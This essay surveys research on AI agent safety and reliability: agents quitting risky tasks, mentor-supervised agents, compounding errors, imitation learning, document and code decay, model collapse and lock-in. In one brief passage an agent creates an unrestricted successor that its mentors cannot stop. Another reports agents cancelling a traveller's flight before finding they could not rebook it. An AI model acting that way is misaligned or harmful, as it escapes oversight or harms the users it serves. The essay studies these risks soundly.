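Telling language models to quit when they cannot rule out harm makes them safer. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with risky, underspecified instructions. This instruction raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

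Agents may also decline a task too late. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one of which they should carry out and one of which they should decline. The best model got both right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. Some agents, for example, cancelled a traveller's flight, discovered that they could not book a suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem.

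### Which policies might the mentor follow?

The algorithm also needs a known class of policies that includes the mentor's. This requirement is reasonable when the mentor is an operator following a temperature limit, but much less reasonable when the mentor supervises an agent that writes software, answers customers and moves money, because nobody can list the rules that mentor might be following.

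Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid this assumption and need no measure of distance. Their agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it treats a very large negative reward as possible. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold.

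Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the imagined penalty is large enough, the agent's own choices will never cause any event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. The required penalty doubles with every extra bit in the program, so 20 more bits make it about a million times larger.

The agent is not computable, so developers could build only an approximation. It also avoids harmless new events along with harmful ones, which may keep it from achieving anything that its mentors could not. The guarantee holds only if the mentors never cause the catastrophe themselves. The agent might also create a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

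### Harm without a single cause

Asking for help works best when one identifiable action causes the harm. At the power station with 100 safety devices, disabling each of the first 99 carries no immediate risk, so the 2024 model gives each of these errors a perfect payoff. The 2025 version can include the loss from reaching a worse state, but only if the agent's description of its situation records how many devices are disabled. Without that number, the agent cannot distinguish a station with 10 disabled devices from one with 99, even though permission to switch off another for maintenance is harmless at the first and disastrous at the second.

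*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that when an agent works in many steps, an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later, so the harm from that action includes everything that follows from it. An agent that asks for help only when an action looks dangerous in itself may pass the last point at which help would have been useful. At the power station, asking before the hundredth error would still prevent the explosion, but the agent will ask only if something distinguishes that error from the 99 before it.

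## Errors that breed further errors

Many errors cause further errors. If a bookkeeping program records the wrong exchange rate, every later invoice that uses the rate is wrong, and so are the budget and the tax return based on those invoices. The harm from the first error then depends on how fast it spreads and how soon somebody corrects it. Other errors last without spreading. A safety device that an AI system leaves switched off at the power station stays off, but this doesn't make the system more likely to switch off another.

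### Growth and repair

Suppose an error does e units of harm in its first step, and its size changes by a factor of 1 + g in each step after that. After n steps its size is e(1 + g)ⁿ, and the total harm so far is

e × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) / g

or simply n × e if g is zero. A difference of one percentage point either side of zero has a large effect. With e = 1:

| Change per step (g) | Size after 200 steps | Total harm by then | Size after 500 steps | Total harm by then |
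|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | 0.13 | 87 | 0.007 | 99 |
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 500 |
| +1% | 7.3 | 632 | 145 | 14,377 |

If g is negative, the total harm from an error can never exceed e/|g|, which is 100 units in this example. Each error then does up to a hundred times the harm it does in the first step. The additive account still works, but the stake bound ρ must be a hundred times larger than the first-step harm suggests. This bound doesn't depend on how long the system runs, and the average harm still falls if training makes errors rarer.

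If g is zero, an error does the same amount of harm in every step until somebody finds it. If g is positive, the total harm rises exponentially with the delay. Finding an error after 500 steps instead of 200 multiplies the total harm by 1.15 when errors shrink, by 2.5 when they persist and by 23 when they grow. A long wait before harm becomes visible is much more dangerous when errors grow. Growth must eventually stop because an error can't destroy more than there is, but most of the value may be gone by then.

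The rate g is the rate at which errors spread minus the rate at which they are repaired. Suppose each unit of error in a company's records creates 0.03 units of new error per step, and routine checks remove 4 per cent of all errors per step, so that g is −1 per cent. To save money, the company then cuts back its checks, which now remove only 2 per cent. The effect isn't visible that day, because the AI system still makes new errors at the same rate and the backlog is the same size. But g is now +1 per cent, and the expected harm from one new error over the next 500 steps has risen from 99 units to 14,377.

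Better training alone doesn't remove this danger, because it reduces the number of new errors but doesn't stop old ones from growing. If g is +1 per cent, one undetected error from the first step is as large by step 500 as 145 new errors.

### Learning to copy an expert

Researchers in imitation learning have produced exact results on how errors persist, shrink and grow. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a skilled driver. It makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the driver encountered, and each step adds at most 1 unit of loss. If mistakes had no after-effects, the program's total loss over T steps would exceed the driver's by about Tε. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the excess can be as large as T²ε.

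One mistake can lead to more by taking the learner out of the situations it knows, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). A skilled driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver don't show how to steer back from the verge. A learner that drifts toward the verge has to guess, and is likely to make more mistakes. In the worst case, the first mistake spoils the rest of the journey, which is half of it on average. If the journey has T steps and the chance of a first mistake at each step is ε, the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly T × ε × T/2, which is of the order of T²ε.

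Ross and colleagues cite a prediction task, analysed by Kääriäinen, in which this really happens. The arithmetic is the same for a learner that continues a sequence alternating between 0 and 1. It works out each symbol from the one before and gets this step right 99.9 per cent of the time. During training, the symbol before is always correct. In use, the learner sees its own last output, so a single slip puts it out of step until a second slip corrects it. It makes an average of 4.7 mistakes over 100 symbols instead of 0.1, and 284 over 1,000 symbols instead of 1. Each slip adds the same loss at every later step until another cancels it, so the quadratic bound describes errors with g close to zero.

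DAgger, the method that AggreVaTe extends, changes the situations on which the learner trains:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached.
3. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the second step repeats.

The recordings soon include the verge and the expert's advice on leaving it. Ross and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, the extra loss falls to about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterward. This is the additive account again, with about Tε mistakes that each add at most u. The proof also connects DAgger to online learning, because it holds for any learner whose average regret approaches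 zero.

The bound then depends on u. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant, as it is when errors shrink. If a wrong turn leads onto a motorway with no exit, even the expert can't recover, so DAgger can't teach the learner to do so. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

### Two revisions to the theory

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, which is often expensive. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that simply copying recordings can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Their learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. The loss is therefore very large when that probability is very low.

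Older analyses bounded the learner's error per step and then assumed that each mistake could ruin the rest of the task. Foster and colleagues instead compare whole runs of the learner with whole runs of the expert. If the learner chooses from N possible policies after seeing n recordings of a task with T steps, their bound on its extra loss is of the order of T × ln N / n, while the older bound had T² in place of T. With T = 100, n = 1,000 and ln N = 10, and ignoring constants, the new bound is 1 unit and the old one is 100, the maximum possible loss on the task.

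A departure from the expert's course can still add as much loss as before. The result improves on the earlier one by showing that such departures are rarer, and Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct for a given ε. The result requires that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, that the expert's policy be among the N candidates, and that the learner use one set of parameters for the whole task. If the expert acts partly at random, a quadratic penalty can be unavoidable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss as a share of the total reward did not rise with the length of the task.

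These guarantees suit tasks where a learner can choose exactly the same action as the expert, such as a chess move or a word, but no learner will exactly match a continuous action such as a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out quickly with or without the expert's control.

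The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system the imitator is in, so if it copies the expert closely, it destabilises one of the two. In the terms of the simple model, g is negative for the system alone and with the expert in control, but positive with the imitator in control. Measuring how quickly disturbances fade under the expert therefore doesn't show how they behave under the imitator.

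In simulations of a deliberately difficult system, doing nothing produced larger errors than any learned policy at first but smaller ones later, because its errors did not build up. The theorem covers imitators that respond smoothly to their situation and are either deterministic or have only a fixed amount of randomness added. Simchowitz and colleagues found that two methods already popular in robotics did better. One is to choose four or eight actions at a time and carry them out without checking the results in between. The other is a diffusion policy, which draws its actions from a more flexible probability distribution. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent the problem. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can, in general, keep errors from growing exponentially.

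### Models that read their own mistakes

A language model writes one word at a time and reads its own earlier output as it goes, much like the learner with the alternating sequence. The usual starting estimate is that if each step is right with probability p, a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. The longest task that succeeds half the time then has about ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. This assumes that p stays the same throughout the task.

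Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested that assumption with a very easy task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had got through fewer than half of the tasks without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

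To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect, so the length of the text was not their problem. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were just as susceptible. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

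Reasoning before each answer removed the self-conditioning effect. Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Their reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. For models without this mode, deleting the history helped, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. These results date from September 2025, and most leading models now reason before they answer, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller danger than it was.

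A model that reasons afresh at each step still has to use the results of earlier steps. *Dude, Where's My State?* (September 2026) separated two kinds of error in a 64-step task that included running sums. In one run, the model made 19 errors because it lacked a value it needed and 26 because it built on a result that was already wrong. It made no other calculation errors. In one setting, accuracy was 16 per cent, but it would have been 36 per cent if each missed value had affected only its own step.

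An error can also persist without growing. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) describes chains of AI agents that passed facts along in messages. After researchers planted a wrong name in a message, the name survived three more hand-offs in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the message format. Nothing else in the messages revealed the right name, so the agents had no way to correct it. The format that lost the most information was the most likely to lose the error.

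### Documents that decay

In ordinary work, the errors that persist are often in the files an AI system edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such errors with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each task comes with its reverse. A model might split a charity's ledger into separate files by expense type, then, in a new session, merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every task.

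They ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, with 19 models. On average, the models lost half of the content. The three best models, all released by March 2026, had the following figures.

| Model | Content intact after 2 interactions | After 20 | After 20 if every round trip lost the same share as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
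| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the first. The documents decayed more slowly than a constant rate of loss would imply, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. When they extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7 per cent, and each of the four models in that test lost at least four times as much in the first 50 interactions as in the last 50. The errors seem to persist and accumulate, with g near zero, rather than cause more errors. One possible reason for the slowdown is that the tasks repeat, so the parts of a document most likely to break have already broken.

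About 80 per cent of the damage came from occasional failures in which a document lost at least a tenth of its score in a single round trip. Better models had these failures later and less often, but 38 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs still included one. An overseer who saw only the average loss of about 2 per cent per round trip would conclude that no single edit could do much harm. Stronger models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it as weaker ones did, and corruption such as a wrong figure in a ledger is harder to notice than a missing page.

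In May 2026, after the results attracted attention, Microsoft Research published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and points out that commercial products can reduce the damage by verifying the work. Python code lost less than 1 per cent on average. Models were also improving quickly. GPT-4o kept 14.7 per cent of the content, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the test, kept 71.5 per cent.

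### Code that becomes harder to change

The good result for Python shows that models can usually change a program's form and change it back, but not what happens when they keep adding to it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems that grow in stages. One begins as a tool for searching Python files, then has to handle JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on the structure of the code, and so on. At each stage, the agent has to extend the program it wrote before. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to structure it and has to build on any bad decisions it makes.

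The researchers measure one kind of decay, structural erosion, by how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already too complicated. They start from cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a piece of code. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 2 each. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 8 each, so erosion is 200/280, or 71 per cent.

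Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' projects. In one, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding nearly identical branches to it. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 across the histories of 473 human-written Python projects. It also rose about five times as fast per stage in the agents' projects as between sampled versions of a typical human project, though this comparison is rough because a stage and the gap between two versions may involve different amounts of work.

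Instructions to avoid bloated code greatly reduced erosion but had little effect on how fast it grew. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but for most models erosion still rose from stage to stage. In the simple model's terms, the instructions reduced e and left g about the same. They also lowered the share of stages at which GPT-5.5's program passed every test, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent.

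The share of stages at which a program passed the tests of its core functions fell from 64.6 per cent at the start of the projects to 35.5 per cent at the end. Messy code may have caused some of this drop, but later stages may simply be harder. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to give agents the same task with different existing code to build on.

### Broken foundations

In November 2026, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 real Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code that the previous request left behind. Hidden tests check the work, but nobody tells the agent the result. Because the conversations are separate, errors can spread only through the code.

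On average, the agents completed 95 per cent of requests taken one at a time. At the end of a chain, the program passed all its tests in 51 per cent of attempts, ranging from 39 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Only 39 per cent of attempts had no failed request or broken test at any point. Independent errors would produce a similar figure, since 0.95²⁰ is 36 per cent, so the share of error-free chains is weak evidence about whether one error leads to others.

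The evidence that errors lead to further errors comes from failure rates after earlier mistakes. The table shows the share of requests that failed, grouped by how many earlier requests were still failing.

| Earlier requests still failing | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 10.6% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 21.7% | 20.1% |
| 3 or more | 21.9% | 30.9% | 20.9% |

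Some of this increase occurs because difficult projects produce both the earlier failures and the later ones. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta took requests that came straight after an undetected mistake and also ran them from the human developers' code at the same point. The requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the agent's broken code than on the developers' code.

Across eleven models, the average success rate on the next request was only 1 percentage point lower when building on agent-written code that had passed every test than when building on human code. This weakens the case that untidy structure causes the later failures, at least over 20 requests in mostly small projects. But the comparison includes only points where the agent's code had passed every test so far, which excludes many of the hardest projects, and erosion of the code's structure may take more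 than 20 requests to cause failures.

The table gives a rough value for g. One unrepaired mistake raises GPT-6 Astra's chance of failing each later request by 4.5 percentage points, so it would cause about one further mistake every 22 requests. On that estimate, errors would not run away in a chain of 20 requests, but they could in a project that continues for several hundred. The true rate is lower if difficult projects explain some of that 4.5-point difference. Agents also repair some mistakes by accident, but only 14 to 33 per cent of the tests that failed ever passed again.

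### Training on a model's own output

Errors can also pass from one generation of models to the next if developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way got steadily worse and lost the rarer parts of the original data first. They called this model collapse.

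A much simpler model shows why. Suppose the first generation estimates the average height of adults from 100 measurements, in a population whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Its typical error is 10/√100, or 1 centimetre. The second generation trains only on 100 heights that the first one generated, so it keeps the first error and adds one of its own. The errors are independent, so their squares add up, and after k generations the typical error is √k centimetres. After 100 generations it is 10 centimetres.

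The range of heights also shrinks. The standard estimate of variance from 100 examples is 1 per cent too low on average, so after 100 generations only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the original variance remains. Very tall and very short people disappear from the data before anyone would notice a change in the average.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers don't usually throw away their old data. If each generation's output joins the pool of real and generated data, the new error in generation i affects only one part in i of the pool. The squared errors in the height example then add up to

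1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error stays below 1.3 centimetres however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression, and found that keeping the old data also prevented collapse in experiments with neural networks that generated text, images and molecules.

Adding to the pool leaves the first generation's error intact even after a thousand generations, so g is zero in both cases. The total stays bounded only because each new error is smaller than the last. Fresh real data make old errors fade. If a tenth of each generation's 100 examples are new measurements of real people, each generation inherits only 90 per cent of the previous one's error, and the typical error levels off at about 2.3 centimetres. Shumailov and colleagues similarly found only minor damage when they kept a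 tenth of the original data in every generation.

A bounded error can still be a problem, because more training of the same kind may not remove it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, shows that if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even a small one, collecting more data can eventually stop improving the model. For example, if 1 per cent of the recorded heights come from a model whose figures are 2 centimetres too high on average, the estimated average height will be 0.02 centimetres too high with a thousand examples or a billion.

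### Checks that make errors die out

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than if the mistake had never happened. After a failed request, some agents received a single message that verification had failed, with no explanation, and one chance to fix the problem. Between 28 and 60 per cent of the newly failing tests then passed, compared with 8 to 30 per cent without the message. When agents received a message after every failed request, the share of chains that ended with a working program rose from 51 to 59 per cent.

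Better information helped agents more than repeated attempts did. Telling an agent which test had failed achieved about as much as rejecting its work three times without a reason. Starting again on the same code without any message did not help, so the benefit came from the information rather than the second attempt. But agents also broke working code during repairs, and the share of chains with this kind of damage rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

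The message in the experiment came from hidden tests that were always right. Other AI models were a poor substitute. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to review finished work, the lenient ones accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong programs, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for whether such a reviewer is worth having. Let p be the chance that a step is right without review, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, r the share of those that the agent then fixes, f the share of correct steps the reviewer wrongly rejects, and b the chance that "fixing" a correct step breaks it. The reliability of each step becomes

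p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Review helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest some realistic values. Suppose p is 95 per cent, the agent fixes 40 per cent of the errors flagged to it, and it breaks 2 per cent of the correct work it is told to fix.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | Reliability per step | Chance that 20 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
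| None | – | – | 95.0% | 36% |
| Strict model (similar to GPT-6 Astra) | 60% | 58% | 95.1% | 37% |
| Lenient model (similar to Claude Opus 5.5) | 23% | 8% | 95.3% | 38% |
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 97.0% | 54% |

The strict reviewer catches most of the errors but barely improves the agent's reliability. Correct steps are much more common than wrong ones, so even rare damage to them cancels nearly all of the gain. If b were 3 per cent instead of 2, this reviewer would make the agent less reliable.

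Engineers have known since the 1950s that an unreliable process can run indefinitely if something restores it often enough. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) applies John von Neumann's version of this idea to chains of AI models. At regular intervals, several checkers examine the work so far and correct it by majority vote before the chain continues. The error then stays bounded for a chain of any length, provided the checkers introduce less error than has built up since the last check.

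How often is often enough depends on g. Suppose errors grow by 1 per cent per step, and a check every m steps removes a share c of them. The errors shrink over time if

1.01ᵐ × (1 − c) < 1

A check that removes 10 per cent of the errors has to happen at least every 10 steps, one that removes half at least every 69, and one that removes 90 per cent at least every 231. When frequent checks are impractical, early steps should have priority, because an error there has more time to spread. Cuadron and Gupta similarly advise users to try out a feature before asking for one that depends on it.

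This calculation assumes that every error has the same chance of being caught, which is rarely true. The agents in the experiment wrote their own tests and submitted their work once it passed, but these tests barely reduced the number of mistakes. An agent that misunderstands a request can easily write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and running the test more often won't reveal it.

Suppose a project contains 100 units of error, and its checks can detect 95 of them but not the other 5. Both kinds grow by 1 per cent per step, and a check every 50 steps removes half of the detectable errors. After 500 steps, the 95 units have shrunk to 13, but the other 5 have grown to 724. A manager who estimated g from the errors the checks found would see them shrinking and conclude that the project was under control.

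## How small advantages become lock-in

A harmful outcome can also grow out of choices that were sensible, or made no difference, at the time. Lock-in is a state, good or bad, that has become very hard or impossible to leave. It often begins with a small lead.

The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. If slightly more drivers keep left, keeping left becomes safer and others join in. A dog running into the road on the first morning could determine which side everybody uses from then on. Economists say such a choice has increasing returns, because each person who makes it makes it more valuable to the next.

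### Two kinds of adopter

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modeled this idea. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half are type R and prefer A, and half are type S and prefer B. Each technology's payoff also rises with the number of people who have already chosen it, n_A or n_B.

Suppose the adopters are clinics choosing between two formats for patient records:

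| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-clinic | 15 + 2n_A | 10 + 2n_B |
| S-clinic | 10 + 2n_A | 15 + 2n_B |

An R-clinic prefers A by 5 units, but each clinic in B's lead offsets 2 of those units, so an R-clinic chooses B once B leads by three clinics. S-clinics likewise switch to A once A's lead is large enough. In general, R-adopters switch when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r, where a_R and b_R are their payoffs from A and B before anyone has adopted either, and r is the gain from each earlier adopter.

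Until one format leads by three, A's lead follows a random walk, rising by one when an R-clinic arrives and falling by one when an S-clinic does. After that, every clinic chooses the leader and the lead only grows. The two switching points are therefore absorbing barriers, which the walk can reach but never leave. Here is one run:

| Clinic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
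| Type | R | S | R | R | R | S | S | S |
| Choice | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| A's lead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If the same eight clinics arrive in the opposite order, the outcome is reversed even though their preferences haven't changed. Three S-clinics come first, giving B a lead of three, and every later clinic chooses B.

A's chance of winning is its distance from B's barrier divided by the distance between the barriers. This chance is 3 in 6 at the start, 4 in 6 with a lead of one and 5 in 6 with a lead of two. Someone who knew every clinic's preferences without knowing the order of arrival could predict that one format would take over, but not which one.

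This result depends on increasing returns. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, gives hydroelectric power as an example of diminishing returns, because the best dam sites are used first. When returns diminish, adopters turn to whichever technology is behind, the barriers push the walk back toward the middle, and early accidents average out.

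### The cost of the first choice

The choice that starts a lock-in can be almost harmless. Suppose 100 clinics with the same preferences each choose a format in turn. Format A gives a clinic 10 + n_A units of benefit, and format B gives 9 + 2n_B because it improves faster with use, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of clinics already using each format. The first clinic would get 10 from A or 9 from B, so it chooses A. The second would get 11 from A or 9 from B, so it also chooses A. Each adoption makes A more attractive while B stays at 9, so no clinic chooses B. The 100 clinics receive 5,950 units in total.

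If the first clinic had chosen B, the second would have received 11 units from B or 10 from A, so it and every later clinic would have chosen B too. The total would have been 10,800. By choosing A, the first clinic gained 1 unit but lowered the group's total by 4,850. An AI system that advised the clinics and was trained on each clinic's immediate payoff would be rewarded for recommending A all 100 times.

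At the start, a subsidy of just over 1 unit would have prevented this. After 50 clinics have chosen A, a sponsor would have to pay 26 clinics in a row a total of about 676 units before any clinic would choose B without a subsidy. By then the switch is no longer worth making, because the remaining 50 clinics would receive 2,900 units from B and 4,225 from A. Sending all the remaining clinics to B raises the total only if no more than 32 have already chosen A.

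### The Pólya urn

An even simpler model uses an urn containing one red ball and one blue. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

In the urn, the expected final share of red always equals the current share. A red first draw makes that share 2 in 3 and a blue one makes it 1 in 3, a difference of 33 percentage points. The difference shrinks with each draw, and by the hundredth it is only about 1 point.

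In this basic urn, both colours can survive. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) draws on a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues about urns with stronger feedback. If returns increase without limit, one colour's share approaches 100 per cent, but nobody can predict which.

### The keyboard dispute

David's example was the QWERTY keyboard layout. Christopher Sholes and his partners developed it around 1870, partly to stop the metal arms of their typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs soon removed the jamming problem, and some had more sensible keyboards, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

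David gives three reasons why QWERTY became locked in. First, a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout, and the first touch typists learned on QWERTY. Second, as more typists learned QWERTY, it became cheaper for an office to use. Third, typists could not easily relearn, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the faster Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

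Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the history of competition between keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divided path dependence into three degrees:

- **First degree:** early events determine the outcome, but no better option is lost. Two equally good record formats would be an example.
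- **Second degree:** the chosen option turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree:** people could have known about a better option and had a feasible way to get it, but did not.

Only the third kind can be remedied, and they argue that it is rare because people who would lose from a bad choice have a reason to prevent it. In the example with 100 clinics, a company that owned format B could pay the first clinic 2 units to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's model excludes this by assuming that nobody owns either technology. That assumption is often wrong for commercial products, but it fits many habits an AI system could spread, such as a way of organising code.

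David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that some of this reasoning is circular. One critic had asked why a company with 3,000 typists would not adopt a better keyboard if one existed. David objected that this treats the market's failure to switch as proof that nothing needed correcting. He also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on those who doubt that markets reach the best outcome.

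Laboratory experiments have not settled whether markets get locked in to a worse platform. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, found that players moved almost perfectly to the better of two platforms even when the worse one began with a monopoly. Heggedal and Helland (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, replicated this result but found that it disappeared when they raised some payoffs for outcomes outside equilibrium, even though this did not make the worse platform any better.

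Galbraith and Kay (2025) argued in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that QWERTY was a near-optimal design for the first typewriters. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's book about the Mississippi, QWERTY puts consecutive letters on neighbouring metal arms only 146 times, compared with 2,358 for Dvorak. This is good evidence that QWERTY did not win by accident, but it does little to show whether people should have kept it after typewriters stopped jamming.

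QWERTY has therefore clearly persisted, but it is doubtful that its persistence caused a loss. Christiano judges choices by the best beliefs available at the time, so only third-degree lock-in counts against the system, even though second-degree lock-in can also cause a large loss.

### When everyone delegates to AI

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's model to people's reliance on AI. Users can accept an AI system's output by default or check it first. They adjust their habits according to how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much work checking takes. If the output is fluent and errors go unnoticed, users can settle into delegating nearly everything. Careful users may then have to do the same to keep up.

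In Hila's equation, the payoff from delegating when n_A people do so is

U_A = P_A(n_A)/C_A + r × n_A

P_A is the quality of the result, C_A is the effort it takes, and r is the benefit from each additional person who works the same way. Quality may rise with adoption at first, but beyond a threshold n† it falls because undetected errors spread and people lose the skill to catch them.

A hypothetical example shows how this can trap people. Suppose there are 100 users and r is 0.5. Checked work has a quality of 100 and takes 2 units of effort. Delegated work takes 1 unit and is just as good when up to 40 people delegate, but each additional person who delegates lowers its quality by 1 point. The same equation gives the payoff from checking.

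| Users who delegate | Quality of delegated work | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| 40 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| 70 | 70 | 105 | 65 |
| 100 | 40 | 90 | – |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each user does better by delegating at every stage, but when everyone delegates, each receives 90 instead of the 100 they had when everyone checked. The first person to go back to checking would receive only about 50.

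The loss is also hard to see. When the 71st person starts to delegate, that person gains 39.5 units and the other 99 lose half a unit each, or 49.5 in total. An overseer who asked the new user whether the system had helped would record a success.

Hila's argument is theoretical. It includes no data or simulation and does not estimate n†. The equation assumes that quality falls, so the model can't show that it will. If quality in the example fell by 0.4 points per person instead of 1, everyone would receive 126 units when all 100 delegated, and the lock-in would be good. Hila also describes ways to avoid the trap, including a lasting minority of careful users and rules that require people to disclose and audit their use of AI.

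### Beliefs that return as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which AI models learn beliefs from people and then repeat them to those people, who take them as independent confirmation. Its mathematical model has N − 1 people and one AI system. All of them estimate the same quantity and receive new, noisy measurements of it at every step. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's belief a weight of λ₂. Nobody accounts for their own belief already being part of the system's.

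What matters is how much confidence returns after a full trip around the loop. A unit of confidence from one person adds λ₁ to the system's confidence, which then adds λ₁λ₂ to the confidence of each of the N − 1 people. The critical value is therefore

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

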